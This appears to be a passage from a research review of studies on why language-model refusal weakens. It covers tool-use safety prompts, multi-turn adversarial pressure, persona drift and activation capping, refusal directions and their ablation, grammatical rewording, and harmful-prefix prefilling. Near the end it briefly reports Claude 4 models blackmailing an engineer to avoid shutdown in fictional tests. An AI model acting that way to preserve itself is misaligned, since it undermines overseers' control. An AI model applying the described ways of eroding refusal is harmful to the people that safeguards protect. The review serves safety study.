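| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety prompt helped every model, and it helped GPT-5.2 most. DeepSeek's gain when the prompt encouraged tool use is misleading, because the model made no tool calls in 35% of those interactions, up from 7%. When DeepSeek did call a tool, the share of interactions without a forbidden call varied only from 14 to 22% across the three prompts.

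Gupta and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in smaller models. They measured how often each model made unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat. A safety prompt lowered this rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral.

Neither study reports how often a safety prompt stops a model from making legitimate tool calls. In chat, such prompts mostly lower the threshold for refusing, and with tools they may also reduce harmful and legitimate calls alike. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many harmless tasks models complete under each prompt.

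Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from what the tools return. The software didn't change the models' willingness to refuse, since they attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. But with the neutral prompt, the share of interactions in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

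## Does refusal weaken over a long conversation?

An agent may work for hours before it receives a harmful request, and a chat can run to dozens of messages. As a conversation goes on, the number of turns rises, the text gets longer, and the subject often changes. Any of these changes could weaken refusal, but in most tests all three happen together, so it is hard to tell which one causes any weakening.

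### When the user keeps pressing

Refusal weakens when a user keeps pressing after being refused. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of an open-weight model play a user with a fixed harmful aim while another copy answered as the assistant. The opening request was either for specialised medical advice or about building weapons, and a separate classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

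| Model | Medical: 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply | Weapons: 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 90 | 46 | 28 | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 43 | 22 | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85 | 38 | 15 | 100 | 52 | 36 |

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% by the sixth and 31% by the fifty-first. Most of the drop therefore came by the sixth reply.

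The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions stay in the context and keep influencing the model. They also acknowledge that a user can pursue a harmful aim in harmless words. They didn't include conversations of the same length without pressure from the user, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of what the user said.

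Models differ greatly in how often their initial refusals later give way. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, this happened to at most 10% of initial refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Refusal also doesn't always weaken steadily with each turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers users who say they plan to treat themselves. Across its models, unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies.

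### Extra turns

An extra turn can make models more cautious. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine proprietary models 60 borderline questions, each asking the model to single out one institution for criticism. When the models first answered a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution, all nine complied with the borderline questions less often, by 17.8 percentage points overall. Claude Opus 5's compliance fell from 29.3% to 10.8%. These questions are much milder than the harmful requests in most refusal tests, but the result is evidence against the idea that any earlier exchange makes a model more compliant.

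One harmless exchange before a harmful request seems to change little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method that switches on when the hidden state at the last token shows a refusal-related signal. The method switched on for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question and answer on the same topic.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, came closer to separating the effect of the number of turns from the effect of their content. In five conversations that had ended with Llama 3 8B giving a harmful answer, they kept the text of that answer fixed and varied how many of the earlier exchanges came before it. A classifier trained on single exchanges labelled the hidden state at each token of the answer as harmful or benign. It labelled fewer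 tokens as harmful when the context included more of the conversation, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first exchange they added.

The researchers then put the whole history into a single user message, without the markers showing which parts the assistant had written. The results were nearly identical. The content of the earlier text evidently mattered much more than the number of turns. But the history also made the input longer, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifier may have detected some difference other than harm between these conversations and its training examples.

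*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports a similar early drop in the refusal projection, from 2.35 for a harmful request alone to 0.13 after one turn of a conversation built to elicit harm.

### Longer text

To test length without adding turns, researchers can pad a single message. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm's harmful tasks. With random tokens after the task, refusal moved in different directions in different models:

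- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the time without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract puts its final rate at about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the initial rate.
- GPT-5 refused very often at every length.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as the input approached its limit of 128,000.

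The padding also damaged the models' general ability. On harmless versions of the tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Long inputs disrupt refusal, but these results give no reason to expect that they generally weaken it.

Length may matter mainly because it dilutes the harmful part of the input. *LongGuard* (2026) tests this in guard classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless filler surrounded a harmful passage, the share of unsafe inputs they caught fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When repeated copies of the harmful passage filled the same space, it fell only from about 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution. A chat model could miss a harmful detail in the same way, but guard classifiers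 only label text, so this is indirect evidence about refusal.

### The Assistant Axis

Comparing conversations that have the same number of turns but different subjects can help test the effect of content. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared conversations on different subjects by measuring how far the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from those of each model's usual assistant persona.

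To find a direction for the assistant persona, they started with 275 other roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An automated judge removed the answers that didn't play the role. The researchers then averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector $\mu_i$ for each role. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for those answers and the average of the *n* role vectors:

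$$a = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i$$

A difference like this exists for any persona chosen as the reference, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and it ordered the roles almost identically in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was close to one end. In the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, so the axis reflects a real pattern in how these models represent characters.

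Lu and colleagues then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pair of simulated user and target model, they ran 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. All three target models stayed within the normal range for the assistant in coding and writing but drifted much further away in therapy and philosophy, whichever model played the user. The number of turns can't explain the difference between domains, although the amount of text per turn might have differed.

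The models moved furthest from the assistant persona in response to emotional disclosures, demands that they reflect on their own nature or describe their experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Technical questions and well-defined tasks kept them close to it. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted much of the variation in the model's next position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. But they didn't use the previous position as a predictor, so the comparison is incomplete. Later messages also depend on how the conversation has gone.

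### From persona drift to harmful answers

To test whether distance from the assistant persona correlates with harmful behaviour, the researchers used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they asked the model to play one of the 275 roles and answer an innocuous question. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further a model's first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

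This test used role-play instructions, so it doesn't show that drift during an ordinary conversation about therapy has the same effect. Lu and colleagues offer only individual cases as evidence for that. In one, Llama moved away from the assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. This was a serious failure to recognise a crisis rather than a failure to refuse a harmful request.

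In another case, refusal returned later in the conversation. Qwen first took on the role of someone who arranges insider trading and consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked ordinary questions about investing, and Qwen's projection moved back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked a harmful question, about how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

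### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. Their method, activation capping, stops the projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. Suppose τ is 5. For a state with a projection of 7, *h* · *v* − τ is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and the state doesn't change. For a state with a projection of 3, the difference is −2, so the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the projection to 5 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Capping adds only enough to reach the minimum, whereas the monitoring method of Leong and colleagues adds a fixed amount.

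The researchers set τ so that a quarter of the projections in their role-play data fell below it. This value was close to the assistant's average projection. They applied the cap at every token in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

On 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, while scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Without capping, 65 to 89% of such prompts had drawn harmful answers across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a reduction of that size.

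The real benefit may be somewhat smaller, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests they report. None of the four ability tests covers harmless requests that sound risky, or fiction and role-play, where keeping a model close to its assistant persona seems most likely to do damage. The capped models did respond better in the case studies, where Qwen stopped encouraging a user's delusions and Llama recognised a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

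### Does drift keep growing?

A model that drifts further with every turn would eventually fail in any long conversation. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift levels off instead. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, which served as the reference:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

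This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In simulated customer service conversations, it stayed within a fairly narrow band. To estimate where it settles, the researchers fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

With *a* = 10 and *b* = −0.5, for example, the divergence tends to rise when it is below 20 and fall when it is above 20. Reminding Llama 3.1 8B of the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the model's estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6.

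A negative *b* is weak evidence of a force pulling the model back, because random fluctuation around any average also makes *b* negative. The flat curves are better evidence, though they cover only about ten turns. The study measures how well models keep to instructions and goals and doesn't test refusal, so it doesn't contradict Salmani and Lewis, whose simulated users were trying to obtain harmful answers.

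Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, controlled for both turns and length. They asked 23 models questions about themselves, such as which programming language they liked best, after part of a real coding session and after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same division into turns. A model might explain after the filler that it has no preferences, but just answer "Python" after the coding session. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much their answers sounded like a standard assistant's.

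Unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect, so the general kind of content seems to matter more than the particular history. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Its average size in these sessions is uncertain, since the scores from five automated judges differed even in direction. The final question was identical in both conditions, so the latest message can't fully determine how the model answers. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations, but they measured hidden states while the models were answering coding questions.

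A short reminder that the model is an AI without preferences raised the score in one of Ding and colleagues' tests from 1.54 to 2.91. Reminders about unrelated topics, such as unit conversions, raised it to about 2. Because the test questions were about preferences, much of the improvement may come from the model simply following the reminder. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a reminder would restore refusal.

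Of the three causes, content has the best support. Text length has large but inconsistent effects, and the number of turns seems to matter little by itself. The best-controlled comparison for refusal is in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, where a web page on the topic of a harmful request lowered refusal far more than an unrelated page of the same length. That test added only one page to one request, and nobody has run an equivalent test over dozens of turns.

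### Is the Assistant Axis a safety direction?

The axis separates the assistant persona from many others, and refusing harmful requests is only one of that persona's behaviours. Zhong and Li computed a similar axis in two smaller models and found it almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B. Moving towards the assistant would therefore lower the refusal projection only slightly, if at all.

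Steering Lu and colleagues' models towards the assistant end of the axis made them safer, so the axis can influence harmful behaviour. But refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly, the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a model playing an extremist suggested organising a boycott when steered, whereas it had suggested sabotage before.

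The projection also doesn't guarantee the behaviour that usually goes with it. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the axis after a coding session. This moved its projection back towards the assistant, but its answers sounded slightly less like an assistant's than before. The test was limited because they steered at only one layer and didn't check whether the text stayed fluent. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant persona. A direction's meaning may also change during a conversation (see "Does a refusal direction keep its meaning when the format changes?").

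For now, "persona direction" is the more accurate name. To call it a safety direction, researchers would need to show that drift in ordinary conversations makes a model more likely to answer the same harmful request, and that capping reverses this without making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

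## Does a refusal direction keep its meaning when the format changes?

Researchers call a direction a "refusal direction" because of what it did in the context where they fitted it. Much of the evidence for drift comes from applying a direction fitted on short chats to role-play, images, tools or multiple choice. If refusal depends on a different direction in those formats, a lower projection on the original one may be unrelated to safety.

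Suppose that $\hat r$ controls refusal in chat and another direction, *w*, controls it in a new context, which also changes the hidden state from *h* to *h* + Δ. The signal that controls refusal then changes by

$$w\cdot(h+\Delta) - \hat r\cdot h = \hat r\cdot\Delta + (w-\hat r)\cdot(h+\Delta)$$

The first term on the right is drift, and the second is the effect of the changed direction. A study that measures only projections on $\hat r$ assumes that the second term is zero.

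### Facts that swap sides

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* tests this assumption for factuality instead of refusal. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the answer word to separate true answers from false ones, then added up how much higher it scored the true answers:

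$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}})\bigr]$$

Here φ is the classifier's score for question *q* with answer *a*. A negative margin means that true and false answers have swapped sides.

The first classifier, trained on questions with no earlier conversation, failed an easy test. The margin turned negative after the user announced an "opposite day" and the conversation included two reversed answers. The classifier may have learned which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the new classifier had to rely on something that stayed the same when the expected answer changed.

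They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both, the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general facts, but on topic questions it fell from 86% to 36% after the first conversation and from 78% to 0% after the second.

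The researchers attribute the swap to the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin changed sign depending on which copy was speaking. Two science fiction stories, including one about a language model becoming conscious, had much less effect than the conversations. The swap was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

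The classifier still worked on general facts, so its direction hadn't lost all its meaning. Claims about the conversation's topic had moved along it, perhaps because it tracks what is true for the character the model is playing. Similarly, an old refusal direction could fail on requests about the conversation's topic but still work on unrelated ones, so a researcher who tested it only on unrelated requests might miss the failure.

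Steering showed more directly that a direction's effect can change. The researchers fitted a second direction just before the answer. Steering along it at that point normally made Gemma say "Yes" more often, but after the chakra conversation it made "Yes" less likely. It worked as usual after the conversation about consciousness, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The researchers didn't steer along the direction on which facts had swapped sides, so the experiment can't show that the swap caused the wrong answers.

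### Eleven directions with similar effects

A direction's meaning can be uncertain even when the format stays the same. Joad and colleagues computed their eleven refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some came from requests for help with crime or hate speech, and others from requests that were incomplete, that the model had no means of fulfilling, or that treated the model as a person. When directions were recomputed from new samples of the same kind of request, their average cosines with each other were 0.96 to 0.99. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the much lower cosines between directions from different kinds of request.

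Yet steering along different directions had similar effects. At the reported strengths, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Rates this high leave little room for differences between directions, but both rates also rose together as the steering got stronger. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen was an exception, since steering along it barely changed either rate.

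The directions did differ in their effects when ablated. Ablating any one of them removed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, and between 1% and 74% in Qwen. Ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds removed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

A simple geometry could produce this pattern. Suppose that each direction combines a component *c*, common to all refusals, with a component $e_i$ of its own, and that all these components have length 1 and are at right angles:

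$$r_i = \frac{c + e_i}{\sqrt 2}$$

Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Steering with strength 10 along any of them adds 7.1 along *c*, so if *c* controls refusal, they all have the same effect. A refusal of the second kind with the state 10$r_2$ has a component of 7.1 along *c*. Ablating $r_1$ lowers that component only to 3.5, which may still be enough for a refusal. Ablating the average of all eleven directions removes it completely.

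The real directions are less regular, but other evidence supports a shared component. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a hidden state down into a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features common to all the kinds of refusal and many more specific to one or a few. One result fits poorly, because ablating the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the combined test, even though the paper's text describes refusals on safety grounds as collapsing under that ablation.

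The specific components seem to affect how a model refuses. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model reply that it didn't understand, while the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it stress that it was an AI. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured such a change in Gemma 2 9B by adding a harm direction while the model processed ten requests about its own instructions. Phrases from a list that included "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size. Because the model already tended to decline these requests, the test couldn't show whether the direction also makes refusal more likely.

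Measurements of drift can mislead because a projection on $r_1$ mixes the two components. If a context removed all of $e_1$ from the state $10r_1$ and left $c$ unchanged, the projection would fall from 10 to 5. A researcher would report a large drift away from refusal, although only the wording of the refusal had changed.

### Grammar or harm?

Harmful test requests are often commands, so a direction computed from them may partly represent grammar. An informal analysis, rejected by the moderators of an online forum, reports that grammar affected projections onto two directions much more than harmfulness did. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a command and a statement about a harmful subject, such as ransomware, and a command and a statement about a harmless one, such as screensavers. The author tested nine models with at most 8 billion parameters. On a direction computed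 from pairs of phrases like "I can't" and "Of course", the effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for harmfulness. On a direction computed from pairs of harmful and harmless commands, the values were 0.613 and 0.006.

The second result is surprising, but the method may have produced it. The author used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the differences within pairs vary most. The standard procedure first subtracts the average difference, which would remove what the harmful commands had in common. The author also averaged the hidden states over whole sentences instead of taking them at the decision position, and a plain statement contains no request to refuse. Without an intervention or replication, the analysis is a reason to control for grammar but not evidence that refusal directions are insensitive to harm.

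Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Mood Matters*. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and gave all the versions to 16 open-weight models. In the worst form, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands. A harm classifier fitted on commands was only about 70% accurate, but its accuracy was about the same on every form, including commands.

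To find out how grammar affects refusal, Klerings and colleagues searched the early layers of Gemma 2 2B for features that responded to grammatical form and would raise the projection on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They amplified one associated with commands. The model then refused all 97 of the harmful requests not phrased as commands that it had previously answered, but only about half to two thirds of the harmless ones, which resembled harmful requests. Suppressing the feature in harmful commands produced a harmful answer in only 8% of cases. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on the combination of harm and command form.

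Three random features, amplified with the same settings, made the model refuse an average of 18% of the harmful requests. But the comparison favored the command feature, because the researchers had chosen it partly for its effect on the refusal projection and had set its strength to push that projection past the usual level for refusals. A stricter control would use features that raise the projection equally but are unrelated to grammar.

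Even so, the projection and the refusals moved together when only the grammatical signal changed. The refusal direction therefore seems to stay connected to behaviour when the grammar changes, but the projection can't be interpreted as a measure of harm.

### Classifiers that learn the format

Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, show that a classifier can easily learn format instead of the concept it is meant to detect. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages of similar length. She then tested it on ordinary chat messages that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and on conversational test items. She trained a second classifier on all four kinds of text. The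 table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled as evaluation.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first classifier's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic style without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the layout seems to have mattered more than the tone.

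*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second classifier as recovering a genuine context signal. But all the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, and one language model wrote all the rewritten chats, so the classifier could have reached these scores by recognising the sources.

A direction can also be highly reproducible and still depend on the prompt's wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, placed identical tasks inside six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use. Across ten models, directions computed from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. The high cosines that Joad and colleagues found within each kind of refusal are therefore evidence of reliable measurement, but they don't establish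 what the directions represent.

Noël also examined the harmful and harmless requests used by Arditi and colleagues. A classifier that only counted how often each word appeared separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. The first figure is less worrying than it looks, because words such as the name of a weapon are part of what makes a request harmful. But a request's length doesn't make it harmful, so differences in length could distort a harm projection.

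Most studies of refusal avoid Devbunova's main problem by giving harmful and harmless requests the same template. Anything the template adds equally to both groups cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The effect of format doesn't cancel if the refused requests are mostly in one format and the answered ones mostly in another.

### Controls for a claim of drift

The easiest control is to include harmless requests in both contexts. Suppose that the average projections on a refusal direction are these:

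| Context | Harmful | Harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| New context A | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| New context B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A and B look the same when only harmful requests are tested. Testing harmless requests too shows that A moved both groups equally, which would resemble a change in the criterion, while B weakened the distinction between them. Harmless requests can also reveal similarities that have nothing to do with refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares requests that models refuse on safety grounds with requests they decline for lack of knowledge. At every layer, the hidden states for these two kinds of request were less alike than those for matched requests that the models answered. Similar hidden states alone would therefore have been poor evidence for a shared refusal mechanism.

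Centring by context means subtracting each context's average state before measuring projections. In the example, chat and A both become 2 and −2, while B becomes 0.5 and −0.5. This removes any common offset that could make harmful and harmless requests seem indistinguishable, as happened with images. But in A, centring removes the whole shift. If that shift lowered refusal, centring would hide a real drift, so researchers need to report both the raw and the centred values.

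Comparing the shift along the refusal direction with the shift along random directions shows whether it is unusually large. A shift of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ in a state with *d* numbers has a typical projection of $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt d$ on a random direction. For a shift of length 64 in a state with 4,096 numbers, that is 1, so a shift of 1 along the refusal direction would be unremarkable. With tools, the shift along the harm direction was no larger than along typical random directions.

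Noël prefers a control that keeps the data and method but shuffles the labels used to define the direction. In one published set of evaluation-awareness scores, directions built from shuffled labels reached 70 to 116% of the original values. For refusal, shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" would show how large a shift the same procedure finds when the labels carry no information about refusal.

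Refitting the direction in the new context and comparing it with the old one tests whether it has rotated, as it partly did with tools. The cosine between the two needs a baseline, such as the cosine between directions fitted on separate halves of the data from one context. The change may be gradual. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fits a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion and finds that each turn's direction is most similar to those of the neighbouring turns.

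Researchers also have to search the layers again. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the researchers computed the English refusal direction at layer 30, where its cosine similarity with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. The refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest around layers 35 to 40, so refitting only at layer 30 could have suggested that the signal had almost disappeared.

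These controls establish what moved, but a researcher needs an intervention to show that the movement changed refusal. The researcher should remove the measured shift in the new context and check whether refusals return to their earlier rate, then add it in the old context and check for the opposite change. Both contexts need testing because the effect of steering can reverse, as it did after the chakra conversation. The researcher should also test a random vector of the same length, since even the random features in Gemma caused some refusals.

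The size of the intervention matters as much as its direction. Joad and colleagues could make Gemma refuse almost everything by steering hard along any of their eleven directions, so restoring refusal with a large vector is weak evidence about why it was lost. The intervention should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checks this by ablating the refusal direction, which made refusals less likely in prose but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter in multiple choice.

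The blank-image experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B comes closest to meeting these requirements. It is less certain that the shift in that experiment lies along a refusal direction, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the direction only on requests without images.

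## Why does training leave refusal tied to format?

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns it into a chat model. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for writing good answers itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares models at different stages and reports almost no refusal in base models but reliable refusal after instruction tuning.

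Researchers have offered three explanations for why training produces refusal that depends on format. They can all be partly right, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow training | Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer | Refusal fails when a format calls for a different first token, and returns once the answer starts with a refusal |
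| Narrow coverage | Safety examples look like chat | Refusal is weakest in formats missing from the safety data, and adding examples in those formats restores it |
| Inheritance | Pretraining already links certain openings and formats to certain kinds of text | A base model shows similar differences between formats before any safety training |

### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic account of shallow safety training, based on two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When the researchers forced the base models to start their answers with "I apologize,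 but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

A base model continues a refusal with more refusal because that is how such texts usually go. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making a few opening words more likely. To test whether chat models had learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same requests and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token *k*:

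$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token *k*, and π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Some of this early difference may come from chat training in general, because the base model has had none. But the chat models' rate of harmful answers also rose from near zero to over 50% when the first tokens of such an answer were already in place, which is direct evidence that their safety depended on the answer's opening.

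Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on answers it writes, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, training rarely penalizes how it would continue a harmful answer.

This account fits formats that restrict the first token, such as an instruction to reply with only a letter. It explains the effect of a blank image less well, because a blank image doesn't restrict how the reply begins.

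### How later work revised the shallow account

Two theoretical papers explain why training concentrates on the start of an answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights that produce them get a training signal from more of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. In its analysis, the first update leaves predictions late in the answer close to the base model's, which keeps later updates there small too.

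Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects this concentration to the refusal direction. Let *h* be the last layer's hidden state at the decision position, *r* the first token of a refusal in the training data, $w_k$ the model's output vector for token *k*, and $p_k$ its current probability for that token. The loss ℓ on the first token then pushes *h* in the direction

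$$-\nabla_h \ell = w_r - \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

Training on a refusal pushes the model's internal state in the direction given by the vector for the refusal's first word minus the average vector of the words the model currently expects. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", this push is similar for every harmful request, whatever its subject, so one direction can come to control many refusals.

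Labunets computed how single training steps would change the hidden states of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. Training on a refusal would move the middle-layer states along the refusal direction, and training on other answers would move them the opposite way. The steps started from the finished model, so they don't show how the direction first formed.

In a second experiment, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the training refusals from one to 16. Among versions that refused at similar rates, around 60%, ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals when the training refusals had more varied first words. This variety might also help refusal carry over to tool use or multiple-choice questions, but Labunets tested only resistance to ablation.

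Safety training can affect more than the first tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request in writing before it states a decision. The trained model differed from the one without this training throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and the difference faded afterwards. How much safety training concentrates on the first tokens therefore depends on what developers train the model to write.

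### Safety examples that look like chat

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the strongest statement of the narrow-coverage explanation. It investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. The researchers added tool definitions to these environments and varied the system prompts more, but left the user's requests unchanged. The tools weren't useful for the requests, yet training on the changed environments substantially reduced harmful actions in the tests. We can't tell how much of the reduction came from the tools, because the system prompts changed too.

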